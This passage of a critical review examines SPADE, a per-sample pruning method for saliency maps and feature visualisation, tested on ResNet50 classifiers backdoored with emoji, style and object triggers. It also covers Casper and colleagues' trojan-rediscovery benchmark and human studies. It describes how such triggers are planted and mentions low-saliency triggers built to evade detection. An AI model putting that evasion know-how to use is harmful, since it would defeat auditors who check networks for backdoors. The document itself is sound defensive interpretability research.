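SPADE improves all ten methods, and the average shortfall from a perfect score drops from 8.99 to 3.45 points. FastSPADE improves nine of the ten and gives about 60% of SPADE's average gain. Sparse FC barely changes the average.

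SPADE helps some methods much more than others. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it. SPADE raises LRP's score from 90.81% to 99.21%, the best result in the table. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a coarse map from the last convolutional layer by a gradient map that discards negative signals. It already scores 98.03% on the dense network, and SPADE adds only a third of a percentage point.

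Guided Grad-CAM on the dense, unpruned network does better than eight of the ten methods do with SPADE. FastSPADE's best result, with LRP, is also 98.03%. For finding an emoji in a picture, the practical gain over the best existing method is therefore about one point. The average gain of 5.54 points comes mostly from bringing weaker methods closer to the best ones.

In the first version of the study, from 2023, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used 140 pictures and also reported standard deviations. LRP's average rose from 90.05% (standard deviation 8.52) to 99.11% (standard deviation 0.81), so its maps became more consistent as well as better, with few bad failures left. Guided Grad-CAM's average rose from 97.82% to 98.12%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 in both cases. With 140 pictures, each Guided Grad-CAM average is uncertain by about 0.14 points, so the gain of 0.3 points could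 be partly chance.

The 2023 version used a second score, the *Pointing Game*, which is the share of maps whose highest pixel lies inside the emoji. The average rose from 81.41% to 87.22%, but three methods got slightly worse. One was Occlusion, which covers one rectangle of the picture at a time and records how much the class score drops. Its Pointing Game score fell from 89.51% to 86.71%. The 2024 version omits the Pointing Game.

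A much larger run used FastSPADE with LRP on 21,121 validation pictures, all those that met the two conditions on the network's answers.

| Trigger works on | Attacker's label | Dense | FastSPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any picture | Albatross | 96.23 | 98.70 |
| Any picture | Bullfrog | 90.92 | 97.87 |
| Red wolves | Goose | 86.75 | 96.62 |
| Wallets | Orangutan | 86.73 | 93.04 |
| Average | | 90.15 | 96.56 |

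The average gives each trigger equal weight. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, so the results for red wolves and wallets come from at most 50 images each. Almost all of the 21,121 images contain one of the other two triggers. The gain is smallest for the albatross trigger, because LRP already finds the fish well on the dense network.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues didn't include an edge detector in their comparison. Emojis have sharp outlines and strong colours, so a program that marks edges will highlight them without using the network. When Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on two backdoored networks, with 100 pictures for each method, they included an edge detector, and only occlusion consistently beat it. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of an AUC of 91% comes from the network and how much from the emoji's appearance. The emoji's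 appearance doesn't explain the gains from pruning, since the dense network and the trace receive the same picture.

The choice of score also matters. Casper and colleagues measured the correlation between each map and the outline of the trigger, and occlusion scored best. Occlusion ranks third from last by AUC on the dense network in the SPADE experiments.

### Other datasets and networks

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues repeated the test on two other datasets, CelebA (photographs of celebrities, labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "mustache") and Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes). They also tried two other networks, ConvNeXt and the smaller MobileNet. For both datasets, they reused the sparsities they had tuned on ImageNet.

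| Network | Dataset | Dense | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CelebA | 80.71 | 88.80 |
| ResNet50 | Food-101 | 83.54 | 95.33 |
| MobileNet | ImageNet | 89.61 | 92.51 |
| MobileNet | CelebA | 89.84 | 92.83 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 86.92 | 89.56 |
| ConvNeXt | CelebA | 90.56 | 91.94 |

Every average improves, but the gains for MobileNet and ConvNeXt are about half those for ResNet50 on ImageNet, or less. For ConvNeXt, the paper's text gives an average gain of 3.99 points on ImageNet, whereas its table gives 2.64. The text also credits SPADE with improving every method there, but in the table Integrated Gradients falls by 1.58 points, to 85.93%. (DeepLift has exactly the same score in that column, so this could be a copying error.)

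SPADE's worst result is with LIME, which hides regions of the picture and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. On CelebA with ResNet50, SPADE lowers LIME's AUC from 75.58% to 62.42%. This may be because LIME runs the trace on pictures with regions blanked out, whereas pruning preserved the network's behaviour only on crops and recoloured copies. But SPADE raises LIME's AUC by 9.5 points on the same dataset with MobileNet, so this can't be the full explanation.

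FastSPADE is also less dependable outside ResNet50. It brought no improvement on MobileNet, perhaps because a small network has fewer connections to spare and needs more accurate pruning. On ConvNeXt, however, it did better than the slower version, averaging 90.42% on ImageNet.

A small trial on BERT, a language model, pruned only the final classification layer and used text without triggers. Of the four results, two scores on each of two datasets, three improved slightly and one got slightly worse.

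### Sparsity alone does not help

SPADE might improve saliency maps simply because sparse networks are easier to explain, regardless of which image is used for pruning. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested this with a network that another method had made 98% sparse during training. They planted the same kind of triggers and applied nine of the ten saliency methods, leaving out LRP. The average AUC was 89.4%, compared with 96.3% for SPADE and 91.0% for the dense network over the same nine methods, so the permanently sparse network did slightly worse than the dense one.

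Later work on networks pruned once for all inputs has found mixed results. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that light to moderate pruning makes raw-gradient maps more faithful, with the best results at about 20%, while Integrated Gradients needs heavier pruning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) finds small effects in pruned vision transformers, a different type of image classifier. One version of the insertion score rose, while another, which corrects for the model's confidence, fell. Neither study used planted triggers.

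The clearest evidence comes from varying the pictures that guide the pruning. In the next table, the saliency map is always for the same triggered picture, but the trace comes from different pictures. The figures are averages over ten saliency methods and 100 pictures.

| Pictures used for pruning | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None (dense network) | 90.1 |
| The picture itself | 95.6 |
| One other picture with the same trigger | 69.7 |
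| 10,240 pictures with the same trigger | 69.4 |
| One other picture of the same class | 58.3 |
| Many pictures of the same class | 56.0 |
| One random picture | 59.3 |
| 10,240 random pictures | 56.0 |

Where the table gives a single picture, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues made altered copies of it as usual. "The same class" refers to what the photograph shows, so for a dog with the fish emoji it means another photograph of a dog.

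Pruning with the wrong picture hurts much more than pruning with the right one helps. With another picture of the same class, several saliency methods drop to about 50%, no better than a random map. LRP holds up best, at 77.6%.

The average falls to 69.7%, about 20 points below the dense network, when a trace from one photograph with the fish emoji is used on others with the same emoji. This suggests that the trace doesn't contain "the backdoor", since the network needs the same connections to get from fish to "albatross" in every photograph. The trace is fitted to a whole picture, including the dog and the grass, and the fish is only a small part of that. If a new picture has a sofa in the background, the trace probably handles the sofa badly, and the errors spoil the map.

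The traces do have something in common, though. Another picture with the same trigger gives 69.7%, about 10 points more than the 59.3% for a random picture. A picture of the same class gives no more than a random one.

Pruning with 10,240 triggered pictures does no better than pruning with one, even though the emoji is the only thing the pictures all have in common. The solver has to reproduce each layer's outputs for the backgrounds too, and 10,240 different backgrounds need many connections. This comparison probably used sparsities tuned for single pictures, which would have left far too few connections. A lower sparsity might therefore give a trace that works for many triggered pictures. But the experiment does show that one trace made with the usual settings can't be treated as a map of the backdoor.

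The kind of alteration matters less than the choice of picture. The standard alteration, random crops with changed colours, averages 95.6%. Hiding random rectangles instead gives 94.8%, and adding random noise gives 91.9%. All three exceed the dense network's 90.1%. Adding noise on top of crops and colour changes lowers the result to 92.9%, possibly because noise weakly activates detectors for things that are not in the picture, so the solver uses some of its few remaining connections on those detectors.

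### Where pruning helps

ResNet50 has four main blocks of convolutional layers followed by the final layer, which holds the class neurons. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues pruned one of these parts at a time to 99% sparsity and left the rest unpruned. Without pruning, the average AUC in this experiment was 90.3%.

| Part pruned to 99% | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| First block | 68.1 |
| Second block | 62.8 |
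| Third block | 57.4 |
| Fourth block | 95.6 |
| Final layer | 90.4 |

Pruning only the fourth block gives nearly all of SPADE's benefit, and any sparsity from 80% to 99.5% in that block works well.

The low scores for the earlier blocks don't show that facets there are already separate or inseparable. Removing 99% of an early block's connections damages everything after it, but milder pruning might do no harm. The search for the best sparsities, which left the early layers fairly dense, got most of its improvement from the last four layers.

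Pruning the final layer leaves the saliency maps almost unchanged, which seems harder to explain. In the simplified albatross neuron, S = uB + vF, the bird and fish features combine only in the final layer, so cutting the weight u there should separate them completely.

The two facts are compatible because of how saliency maps work. In a photograph of a dog with the fish emoji, the bird detector B is inactive, and small changes to the pixels do not activate it, so it contributes almost nothing to a gradient map even in the dense network. Cutting u therefore removes almost nothing from the map. Feature visualisation starts from noise and can produce a bird, so the same cut could change its output a lot. The layer experiment shows where pruning improves saliency maps, which may not be where it separates the neuron's facets.

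### Separated facets or less noise

Pruning could improve the maps just by making the gradients less noisy, without separating any mixed neurons. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to a picture 100 times and comparing the resulting gradients. The average similarity across 100 pictures rose from 0.7355 in the dense network to 0.7721 in the trace, on a scale where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction.

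The pattern of gains partly fits this explanation. SPADE greatly improves the raw gradient, which has no noise reduction of its own. It helps Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM much less, and both already reduce noise by discarding negative signals on the way back through the network. Input × gradient is an exception, because it gains more than any other method even though multiplying by the input also reduces noise.

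SPADE improves Occlusion and LIME by 7.1 and 4.8 points on ImageNet. Both methods hide parts of the picture and record how the network's output changes, without using gradients, so less noisy gradients can't explain the improvement. Perhaps the trace responds less to the rest of the picture when part of it is covered, which would be closer to separating the trigger from its surroundings, but the experiments don't measure this directly.

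### Tuning on triggers and testing on triggers

This evaluation may be circular. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues chose each layer's sparsity by testing which value let SPADE best locate planted emojis, then reported how well SPADE locates them. The two steps used different pictures but the same emojis and network, so the tuning might simply have found settings that make maps favour small, bright, sharp-edged patches.

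Several results are evidence against this. With sparsities taken from ImageNet, the average still rose by 8 points on CelebA and 12 on Food-101, although the triggers were again small patches. On 140 ImageNet pictures, the untuned rule, under which sparsity rises evenly from layer to layer, raised the average from 90.09% to 93.51%. The tuned sparsities raised it to 95.78%, so about 60% of the gain remains without any tuning on triggers.

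The main reply is a test on clean photographs that uses two scores, insertion and *deletion*. Insertion adds pixels from the photograph to a blank image, starting with the map's highest-ranked pixels, and deletion removes them from the full photograph in the same order. If the ranking is good, the network's confidence in its original answer rises quickly during insertion and falls quickly during deletion. Each score is the area under the confidence curve, as a percentage of the confidence for the full photograph, so a good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

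Because the maps come from the trace and the confidence comes from the original dense network, the test also checks whether what someone learns from the trace applies to that network. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran the test only with FastSPADE, in one version with sparsities tuned on triggers and in another with sparsities tuned on the insertion score.

| Network used for the map | Insertion | Deletion |
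|---|---|---|
| Dense | 44.18 | 10.62 |
| FastSPADE, tuned on triggers | 47.20 | 9.82 |
| FastSPADE, tuned on insertion | 47.25 | 9.81 |
| Sparse FC | 44.64 | 10.91 |

The result for FastSPADE tuned on triggers answers the objection, because its settings were chosen using emojis and the test contains none. Its insertion score improves by 3.02 points and its deletion score by 0.80. The paper's text gives the deletion improvement as 9.80, which does not match its table. According to the text, eight of ten methods improve on both scores, but in the table deletion improves for only seven.

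The gains are modest, and more than half of the improvement in insertion comes from occlusion, which rises from 32.76 to 48.95. The other nine methods gain about 1.6 points on average. LIME has by far the best insertion score on the dense network, 73.19, but drops to 65.42 with FastSPADE. As with Guided Grad-CAM and the emojis, pruning raises the average but doesn't help the method that was already best.

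The two scores also have problems, which researchers have documented more fully since 2024. A half-filled image is unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may fall as much because the image is unfamiliar as because evidence has been removed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of saliency methods depends on what replaces the missing pixels, and concludes that the scores are unreliable as currently used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that the number of pixels changed at each step matters. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that beats the leading methods on existing scores.

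Even if the insertion score is reliable, a high score shows only that the chosen pixels are enough to produce the answer. It does not show that the network reaches the answer by the same internal route, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out. The test therefore supports SPADE's maps more than the idea that a trace shows how the dense network processed the picture.

The clean-photograph test makes it unlikely that SPADE's gains come purely from tuning on emojis, but it does not show that the gains are nearly as large on ordinary pictures. The backdoored networks allow a stronger test, which Soltani Moakhar and colleagues did not use. Yang and colleagues take the pixels that a map ranks highest in a triggered picture and replace them with the same pixels from the clean original. If the map is right, this removes the trigger and leaves an almost normal photograph, so the network should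 return to its correct answer. The test avoids blank areas in the picture, and it can also reveal maps for which replacing the pixels disrupts the attacker's label without restoring the correct one.

### Triggers that are not patches

Every trigger in these tests is a small emoji in one place. The AUC would be undefined for a trigger that changed the whole picture, such as a faint pattern blended over every pixel, because there would be no pixels outside the trigger to compare with. Casper and colleagues included triggers of this kind in their networks. For example, repainting the whole picture in the style of jaguar fur changes the label. But they too used only patch triggers when they tested saliency methods.

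This limits what the results show about security. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that patch triggers concentrate a network's attention on a small area, so methods that look for this concentration struggle with blended triggers. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, an attacker who knows about these defences can also design a low-saliency trigger.

However, invisible triggers are not necessarily harder to locate. Yang and colleagues varied how visible a trigger was and found, to their surprise, that making it clearer did not improve the saliency maps. They suggest that a network needs to change less to learn an obvious trigger. In their tests, saliency methods that score individual pixels also did well on invisible triggers that differ from picture to picture. Pruning for one picture might also help with these triggers, or it might remove the many weak connections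 that a faint, spread-out trigger depends on.

The tests with planted triggers also score only saliency maps. A saliency map depends on how the network responds to one photograph and to copies of it with small changes or hidden parts, and pruning preserves the network's behaviour only on these images. Feature visualisation searches much further from the photograph, among images that may look nothing like it. A trace can therefore locate the fish emoji almost perfectly in a picture of a dog, even though the picture synthesised for the trace's albatross neuron still blends fish and bird.

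## What the separated neurons look like, and whether the pictures help people

A synthesised picture is harder to judge than a saliency map because it may contain only fragments of the emoji, or none of it. To see whether pruning separates a neuron's facets, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues first used their two-circle network, whose whole behaviour can be shown in one drawing.

### Two circles with one label

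The network has a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. It learned to output 1 for points inside either circle and −1 for all other points, with nearly 100% accuracy. Its output neuron therefore has two facets, one for each circle, and a "picture" of the neuron is a point.

Ordinary feature visualisation found only the larger circle, so Soltani Moakhar and colleagues pruned the network for one chosen point and ran the visualisation again. The search then ended in whichever circle the point came from, including the smaller one, which it had never found in the unpruned network.

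No point lies in both circles, so the two facets can't blend. The problem is that the search finds the larger circle and misses the smaller one, and there are two possible reasons for this. More starting points may lie on slopes that lead to the larger circle, in which case enough restarts would eventually find the smaller one. Or the neuron's score may peak higher in the larger circle, because its centre is further from any point labelled −1. Restarts wouldn't help then, since even a perfect search for the maximum would miss the smaller circle.

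*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the general criticism that maximising images may miss features that excite a unit to, say, 70% of its maximum. A trigger could easily be such a feature. To make the network label a dog "albatross", the fish emoji only has to lift the albatross score above the other 999 scores, even if it excites the neuron less than the best possible bird would.

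Pruning avoids this problem by changing the function that the search maximizes. Once the connections that support the larger circle are gone, the smaller one can be the highest maximum left. But pruning preserves the network's output only around the chosen point, and the output elsewhere can drift. A maximum near that point might therefore partly reflect the fitting, and the result may look better than it is. Choosing a point close to the edge of the smaller circle would be a good test, because the search should still end at the circle's centre if the trace has kept the whole facet.

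### Bird and fish

The albatross neuron of the backdoored ResNet50 is a more realistic case. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues described its pictures in the 2023 version of their paper. In the dense network, the neuron's picture mixed bird and emoji. When the network was pruned for a clean photograph of an albatross, the picture clearly showed the bird's head and neck. When it was pruned for a photograph with the fish emoji, the picture matched the emoji.

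They made the same comparison for the goose, orangutan and bullfrog neurons. Each row of their grid has a picture from the dense network, one from the trace of a clean photograph and one from the trace of a triggered photograph. They describe only the albatross pictures but conclude from the whole grid that pruning effectively separates the trigger from the true class.

The trace of a triggered photograph also keeps connections for the dog and the grass, but these probably don't show up in the albatross neuron's picture because they barely excite that neuron. A boat photograph with the emoji on it could be a harder case, because sea and sky may count as evidence for an albatross even without a trigger.

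### Match heads and flames

The most prominent example in the 2024 version is a network with no backdoor. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues examined two photographs, of a matchstick and a spotlight, that the network had wrongly labelled "lighter, igniter". The dense network's picture of the lighter neuron did not help explain either mistake. The trace for the matchstick produced a pattern of match heads, and the trace for the spotlight produced flames. The researchers suggest that the network may wrongly treat match heads and flames as signs of a lighter.

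This example is closer to what someone debugging a real network would want, but it is harder to check. Nobody planted the match heads, so there is no independent record that the neuron responds to them. The two facets are also related to each other and to the class, since many lighters in photographs are lit and a flame is fairly good evidence of a lighter.

The picture may also reflect the photograph more than the neuron. The matchstick's trace keeps connections that process match heads, so match heads might appear in any neuron's picture. This would be easy to check, because one trace can produce pictures of all 1,000 class neurons. If the same trace also produced match heads in the picture for "teapot", the lighter picture would explain little about the mistake. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

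All these pictures, from both networks, are selected examples without a score. They are good evidence that separation can happen, but there is no count of how many traces produced a recognisable emoji and how many produced another jumble, so we can't tell how often it does.

### A study with 24 volunteers

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also tested whether people can use such pictures. They took a standard ResNet50 without a backdoor and randomly sampled 100 photographs that it had misclassified. For both the correct class and the class the network chose, they used Score-CAM to find the region of each photograph that mattered most to the dense network. They kept only photographs in which the two regions did not overlap.

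Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a desk, and the network answered "cup" when the correct label was "desk". A volunteer would see the whole photograph, a crop of the cup, a crop of the desk, and a synthesised picture of either the cup neuron or the desk neuron. The volunteer would then choose the crop that matched the synthesised picture, without knowing which class it was for. They could decline to choose if both crops matched well or neither did.

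The synthesised picture came from either the dense network or the trace for that photograph. With 100 photographs, two classes and two kinds of picture, there were 400 possible tasks. After a few training screens, 24 volunteers completed 746 randomly assigned tasks, an average of 31 each. They were unpaid, but the most accurate volunteer won 40 euros.

| Response | Dense network | Trace |
|---|---|---|
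| Undecided | 22.9% | 12.6% |
| Agreed with Score-CAM | 56.7% | 69.8% |
| Disagreed with Score-CAM | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Agreed, leaving out the undecided | 73.6% | 79.9% |

Pruning therefore raised overall agreement by 13.1 points. This combines two changes, because overall agreement is the share of tasks on which people decided, multiplied by the share of those decisions that agreed:

- dense network: 0.771 × 0.736 = 0.567
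- trace: 0.874 × 0.799 = 0.698

If people had abstained less often but their decisions had agreed at the same rate as before, the result would have been 0.874 × 0.736 = 0.643, a gain of 7.6 points. If we change the agreement rate first, the drop in abstentions accounts for 8.2 points. Either way, about three fifths of the total gain comes from fewer abstentions.

Those extra decisions have some value, since a picture that nobody can interpret is no use. But volunteers who abstained could have guessed instead. If they had all tossed a coin, agreement would have been about 68% for the dense network and 76% for the traces, which reduces the gap to 8 points.

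It is less certain that people's decisions became more accurate. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues give no margins of error. If the 746 ratings were split about evenly between the two kinds of picture, the overall gain of 13.1 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain among people who decided is 6.3 points with a standard error of about 3.4, which is weaker evidence. Both standard errors are probably too small, because the calculation treats the ratings as independent even though only 24 people made them. On the other hand, people who abstain less usually decide harder cases, which would tend to lower their accuracy, but here it rose.

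### What counts as correct

In 2023, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues labelled the matching answers "correct attribution". In 2024, they changed the label to "agree with Score-CAM", although the introduction still refers to a ground truth. The new label is more accurate because, unless the experimenter planted a trigger, nobody knows what made the network misclassify a photograph.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced Score-CAM, a method for explaining networks. It starts with activation maps, which are grids showing where in a photograph each group of neurons is active. It weights each map by how highly the network scores the target class in a forward pass based on that map, then adds the weighted maps. Unlike many saliency methods, it doesn't use gradients.

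If Score-CAM picks the wrong region, a volunteer who correctly reads an accurate picture is counted as disagreeing. Random mistakes like this would pull both results towards 50% and make pruning look less useful than it is. Shared biases would do the opposite. For example, if Score-CAM and people both favour whole objects over backgrounds, they may agree even when the network relied on the background.

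Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran Score-CAM on the dense network, which has the advantage that the traces did not influence which regions counted as right. The higher agreement is therefore some evidence that people learned about the original network and not just its pruned version.

The rule against overlapping regions also shaped the sample. Many classification errors involve a single object, such as a dog whose breed the network gets wrong. Both classes would then usually depend on the same region, so the study would leave the photograph out. The remaining photographs probably mostly show two separate objects, where a roughly recognisable picture is enough to choose between the crops.

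### Compared with what?

People can sometimes do such tasks without seeing a picture of what the neuron responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different place covered, and asked which would excite a given unit more. People were right 60% of the time with no further help and 68% after seeing synthesised pictures of what the unit responds to, so most of their success came from the photographs alone.

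The SPADE study has no condition without a synthesised picture, but one is hardly necessary. The picture was equally likely to represent either class, so someone who ignored it would match Score-CAM in about half of their decisions. Participants shown pictures from the dense network matched it in 73.6% of theirs, so the pictures are informative even without pruning.

A comparison with real photographs would have been more useful. Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which of two photographs would strongly excite a group of neurons. People were right 82% of the time after seeing synthesised pictures and 92% of the time after seeing photographs that strongly excited the same neurons. With only one example to learn from, the figures were 65% and 73%. The SPADE volunteers also had only one picture, and a few photographs of cups might have helped them more than any synthesised cup.

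The study also hid the name of the class, which anyone debugging a classifier would normally know. Someone who knows that the network predicted "cup" can look for the cup without a picture of the neuron. Hiding the name fairly tests how much information a picture contains, but it shows little about how much the picture helps someone who already knows the name.

Better ways of synthesising pictures might also reduce the need for pruning. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that this method produces repetitive patterns on ResNet50 that are hard to interpret. Their own method adjusts a picture until the activations it causes in several layers are distributed like those from a set of real photographs, rather than maximising a neuron's activation. They report, based partly on a study with people,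 that the resulting pictures are easier to understand.

Neither alternative deals with backdoors, though. If an auditor has only clean photographs, the ones that activate the albatross neuron most strongly will show birds. For a class neuron, Görgün and colleagues choose reference photographs at random from the class, so clean albatross photographs would presumably produce a clear picture of a bird with no trace of the fish.

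The SPADE study doesn't settle this either, because it used a clean network. The volunteers never saw the separated pictures of albatross and fish or any other picture of a trigger, and they never compared two facets of the same neuron. Their results are evidence that pruning makes pictures easier to match to a photograph, which could happen even if pruning didn't separate a neuron's features.

### Separation or less noise

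Soltani Moakhar and colleagues only conjecture that SPADE works by separating mixed responses. In an appendix, they say their "primary intuition" is that pruning helps by reducing noise.

Their evidence is that the gradients of noisy copies of a photograph became more similar, with the similarity rising from 0.7355 to 0.7721. This means the angle between two gradients fell from about 43 degrees to about 39. The similarity improved in every layer, but the change is small, and the experiment doesn't test whether it is why the pictures improved.

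Feature visualisation follows the gradient over many steps, and a noisy gradient can fill the picture with meaningless texture. A steadier gradient might make the picture easier to recognise, so people would abstain less often. The drop in abstentions was the largest effect in the human study, so the study fits this explanation as well as it fits separation.

The two explanations also overlap. According to *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), the noise comes from irrelevant features that are slightly active and so pass through the ReLU function, giving unimportant parts of the photograph a non-zero gradient. For a photograph of a dog with the fish emoji, a weakly active bird detector would be one of these features. Cutting its connection would remove both some noise and some of the bird facet.

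However, the result with the two circles is hard to explain by noise reduction alone. A steadier gradient in the unpruned network should lead the search more reliably to the larger circle, not the smaller one. The albatross neuron is also hard to explain this way. If pruning only removed noise, the clean and triggered photographs should both lead to a sharper version of the same blend, but one led to a bird and the other to a fish. If those pictures are typical, at least part of the effect is separation. The case for separation is weaker for saliency maps, since the unwanted facet is usually inactive in the photograph anyway.

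Removing noise without pruning is one way to tell the explanations apart. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) does this by filtering out the high-frequency part of the gradient, which changes sharply from one pixel to the next. The filtered gradient predicts small changes in the network's output almost as well as the original. Someone could use filtered gradients to synthesise a picture of the albatross neuron in the dense network. The picture should become as clear as those from the traces if noise is the main problem, but remain a blend of bird and fish, only smoother, if the problem is mixed facets.

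A more direct test is to prune a network for one facet and measure the effect on the other. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) did this before SPADE, using a group of neurons in the image classifier AlexNet that responds both to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They scored the small filters that feed this group by how much each contributed to its response to terriers, and removed the lowest-scoring ones. They then did the same for metal cylinders.

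Each pruned network kept its response to the pictures it was pruned for up to high sparsities, but lost its response to the other kind at much lower sparsities. The two networks shared most of their first layer and used increasingly different filters in later layers. Their feature visualisations also clearly differed. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and cylinder pictures, split them randomly into two halves and pruned for each half. Each network then responded to both halves equally well, so pruning alone had not caused the separation. A second group, which responds to monkey faces and written text, gave similar results.

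This is good evidence that some naturally mixed neurons have separable inputs. Hamblin and colleagues either removed a filter or left it unchanged, so the separate responses must already have existed in the original network. SPADE also adjusts the surviving weights, which makes it harder to rule out that the pruning created part of the response. Hamblin and colleagues also used a group of pictures for each facet, while SPADE uses copies of one picture.

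One could run the same test on SPADE by making one trace from a picture of a clean albatross and another from a picture of a triggered dog, then measuring the albatross neuron's score in each trace on new bird pictures and new triggered pictures. If pruning separates the facets, each trace should keep one response and lose most of the other. If pruning only reduces noise, both responses should remain or weaken together.

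Traces work poorly on unfamiliar photographs, so the experimenter could use one photograph of a dog throughout and paste either the fish emoji or a cut-out albatross onto the same spot. A third trace, made from a mixture of both versions at the same sparsity, would serve as the control. If its pictures were as clear as those from the other two traces but still blended bird and fish, the clarity would come from less noise, and the separation in the other two would come from the choice of photograph.

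## Finding an unknown trigger from visualisations

If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "albatross" and an auditor is given that photograph, the auditor has a known case to explain. Without such a photograph, the auditor has only the network and some clean pictures, and must search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like or whether it exists.

As tested so far, sample-aware pruning helps when the trigger is known, because the fish appears in the visualisation only if the trace comes from a photograph that contains it. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues write that SPADE is not designed to show every concept that activates a neuron, and they leave systematic searches for spurious correlations to future work. They suggest combining SPADE with clustering to find larger trends in the data, but this would not reveal the fish if no photograph in the data contained it.

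The two tasks overlap when the trigger is an everyday object. In one of the backdoors that Casper and colleagues planted, a fork in the picture tends to make the network classify it as "cicada". Any large collection of clean photographs includes some forks, so an auditor could look for photographs of dinner tables that the network classifies as "cicada" and make a trace from one of them. If the trigger is a sticker that only the attacker uses, the collection won't contain any photographs of it.

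### Twelve triggers to rediscover

Casper and colleagues designed their 2023 benchmark for searches in which the trigger is unknown. Their backdoored ResNet50 contains twelve triggers, including the four emoji triggers reused in SPADE's tests.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style | jaguar fur, elephant skin, jelly beans, wood grain | 82–100% |
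| Natural feature | fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% |

Style triggers repaint the whole photograph. For the natural-feature triggers, the researchers used an object detector to find training photographs that already contained an object such as a fork, and changed only the labels. Half of the patch and style triggers work on only one class of photograph. For these, the researchers also put the trigger on photographs of other classes and kept the original labels, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class.

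They then tried nine methods of synthesising pictures. They gave each method the attacker's label (and the class of photograph, if the trigger required one), used it to generate 100 pictures per trigger, and kept the ten that best met the method's own objective.

Four of the nine methods are versions of feature visualisation. Each one visualises either the class neuron or ten neurons from the layer before it, and builds the image in one of two ways. The *Fourier* version, standard since 2017, builds the image from waves and adjusts the strength of each wave. The *CPPN* version uses a small network to calculate each pixel's colour from its position, and adjusts that network's weights. This favours smooth shapes. The other five methods search for something that changes the classification of a photograph when added to it.

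The judges were 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine methods. For each trigger, people chose from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
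|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, class neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| CPPN, class neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

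Scores a little above 12.5% are weak evidence, because people who can't recognise anything don't guess evenly. If the pictures look like a busy texture, many people will pick the most textured option. The Fourier pictures average 12% overall but score 30% and 35% on jaguar fur, and TABOR's 27% on styles may have a similar cause. Casper and colleagues conclude that no method was successful on style triggers in general.

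A strong backdoor is not necessarily easy to find. People recognised the natural features most often from the best methods' visualisations, even though these triggers have by far the lowest attack success rates. Almost nobody recognised the style triggers, which almost always work.

### Why the weaker methods failed

People did no better than guessing with either Fourier version. From Fourier pictures of the albatross neuron, 19% picked out the clownfish, but 75% did from CPPN pictures of the same neuron in the same unpruned network, so the network did not prevent people from finding it.

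Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also used the 2017 method, so a CPPN picture of the dense network's albatross neuron would have been a stronger baseline for SPADE. But CPPN pictures are not reliable either. For the goose neuron, only 1% of people chose the strawberry, far fewer than expected by chance.

TABOR searches for a pattern and a region of the image to place it in that together change the network's labels for many photographs. Penalties on size keep the pattern compact. Its developers recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger, more complex ones. Casper and colleagues reproduced the results on small triggers and then tuned the method for ImageNet, but people rarely recognised any triggers from its visualisations other than the strawberry (47%) and the jelly beans (45%).

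Visualising inner neurons might seem the better approach for a mixed class neuron. In the simplified albatross neuron, S = uB + vF, a picture of F alone would show the fish without the bird. In practice inner neurons did worse than the class neuron, with 24% against 37% for CPPN pictures. (The two Fourier versions both scored 12%, so they can't be used to compare.)

Casper and colleagues give two reasons why a trigger can be hard to find by visualising inner neurons. A network usually recognises something like a trigger through a pattern of activity across several neurons, so a single neuron may not show it clearly. Visualising a set of ten inner neurons also shows people features that have little to do with the trigger and distract them from it.

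The way they chose the ten neurons may also have contributed. They ran validation photographs through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept those that raised the class score most on average. A detector for the fish emoji barely activates on ordinary photographs, so doubling its activation barely raises the score. The selection therefore favours neurons that respond to birds. The result is evidence against visualising inner neurons chosen on clean photographs, which are all that a blind auditor has, but not against visualising F if someone could identify it.

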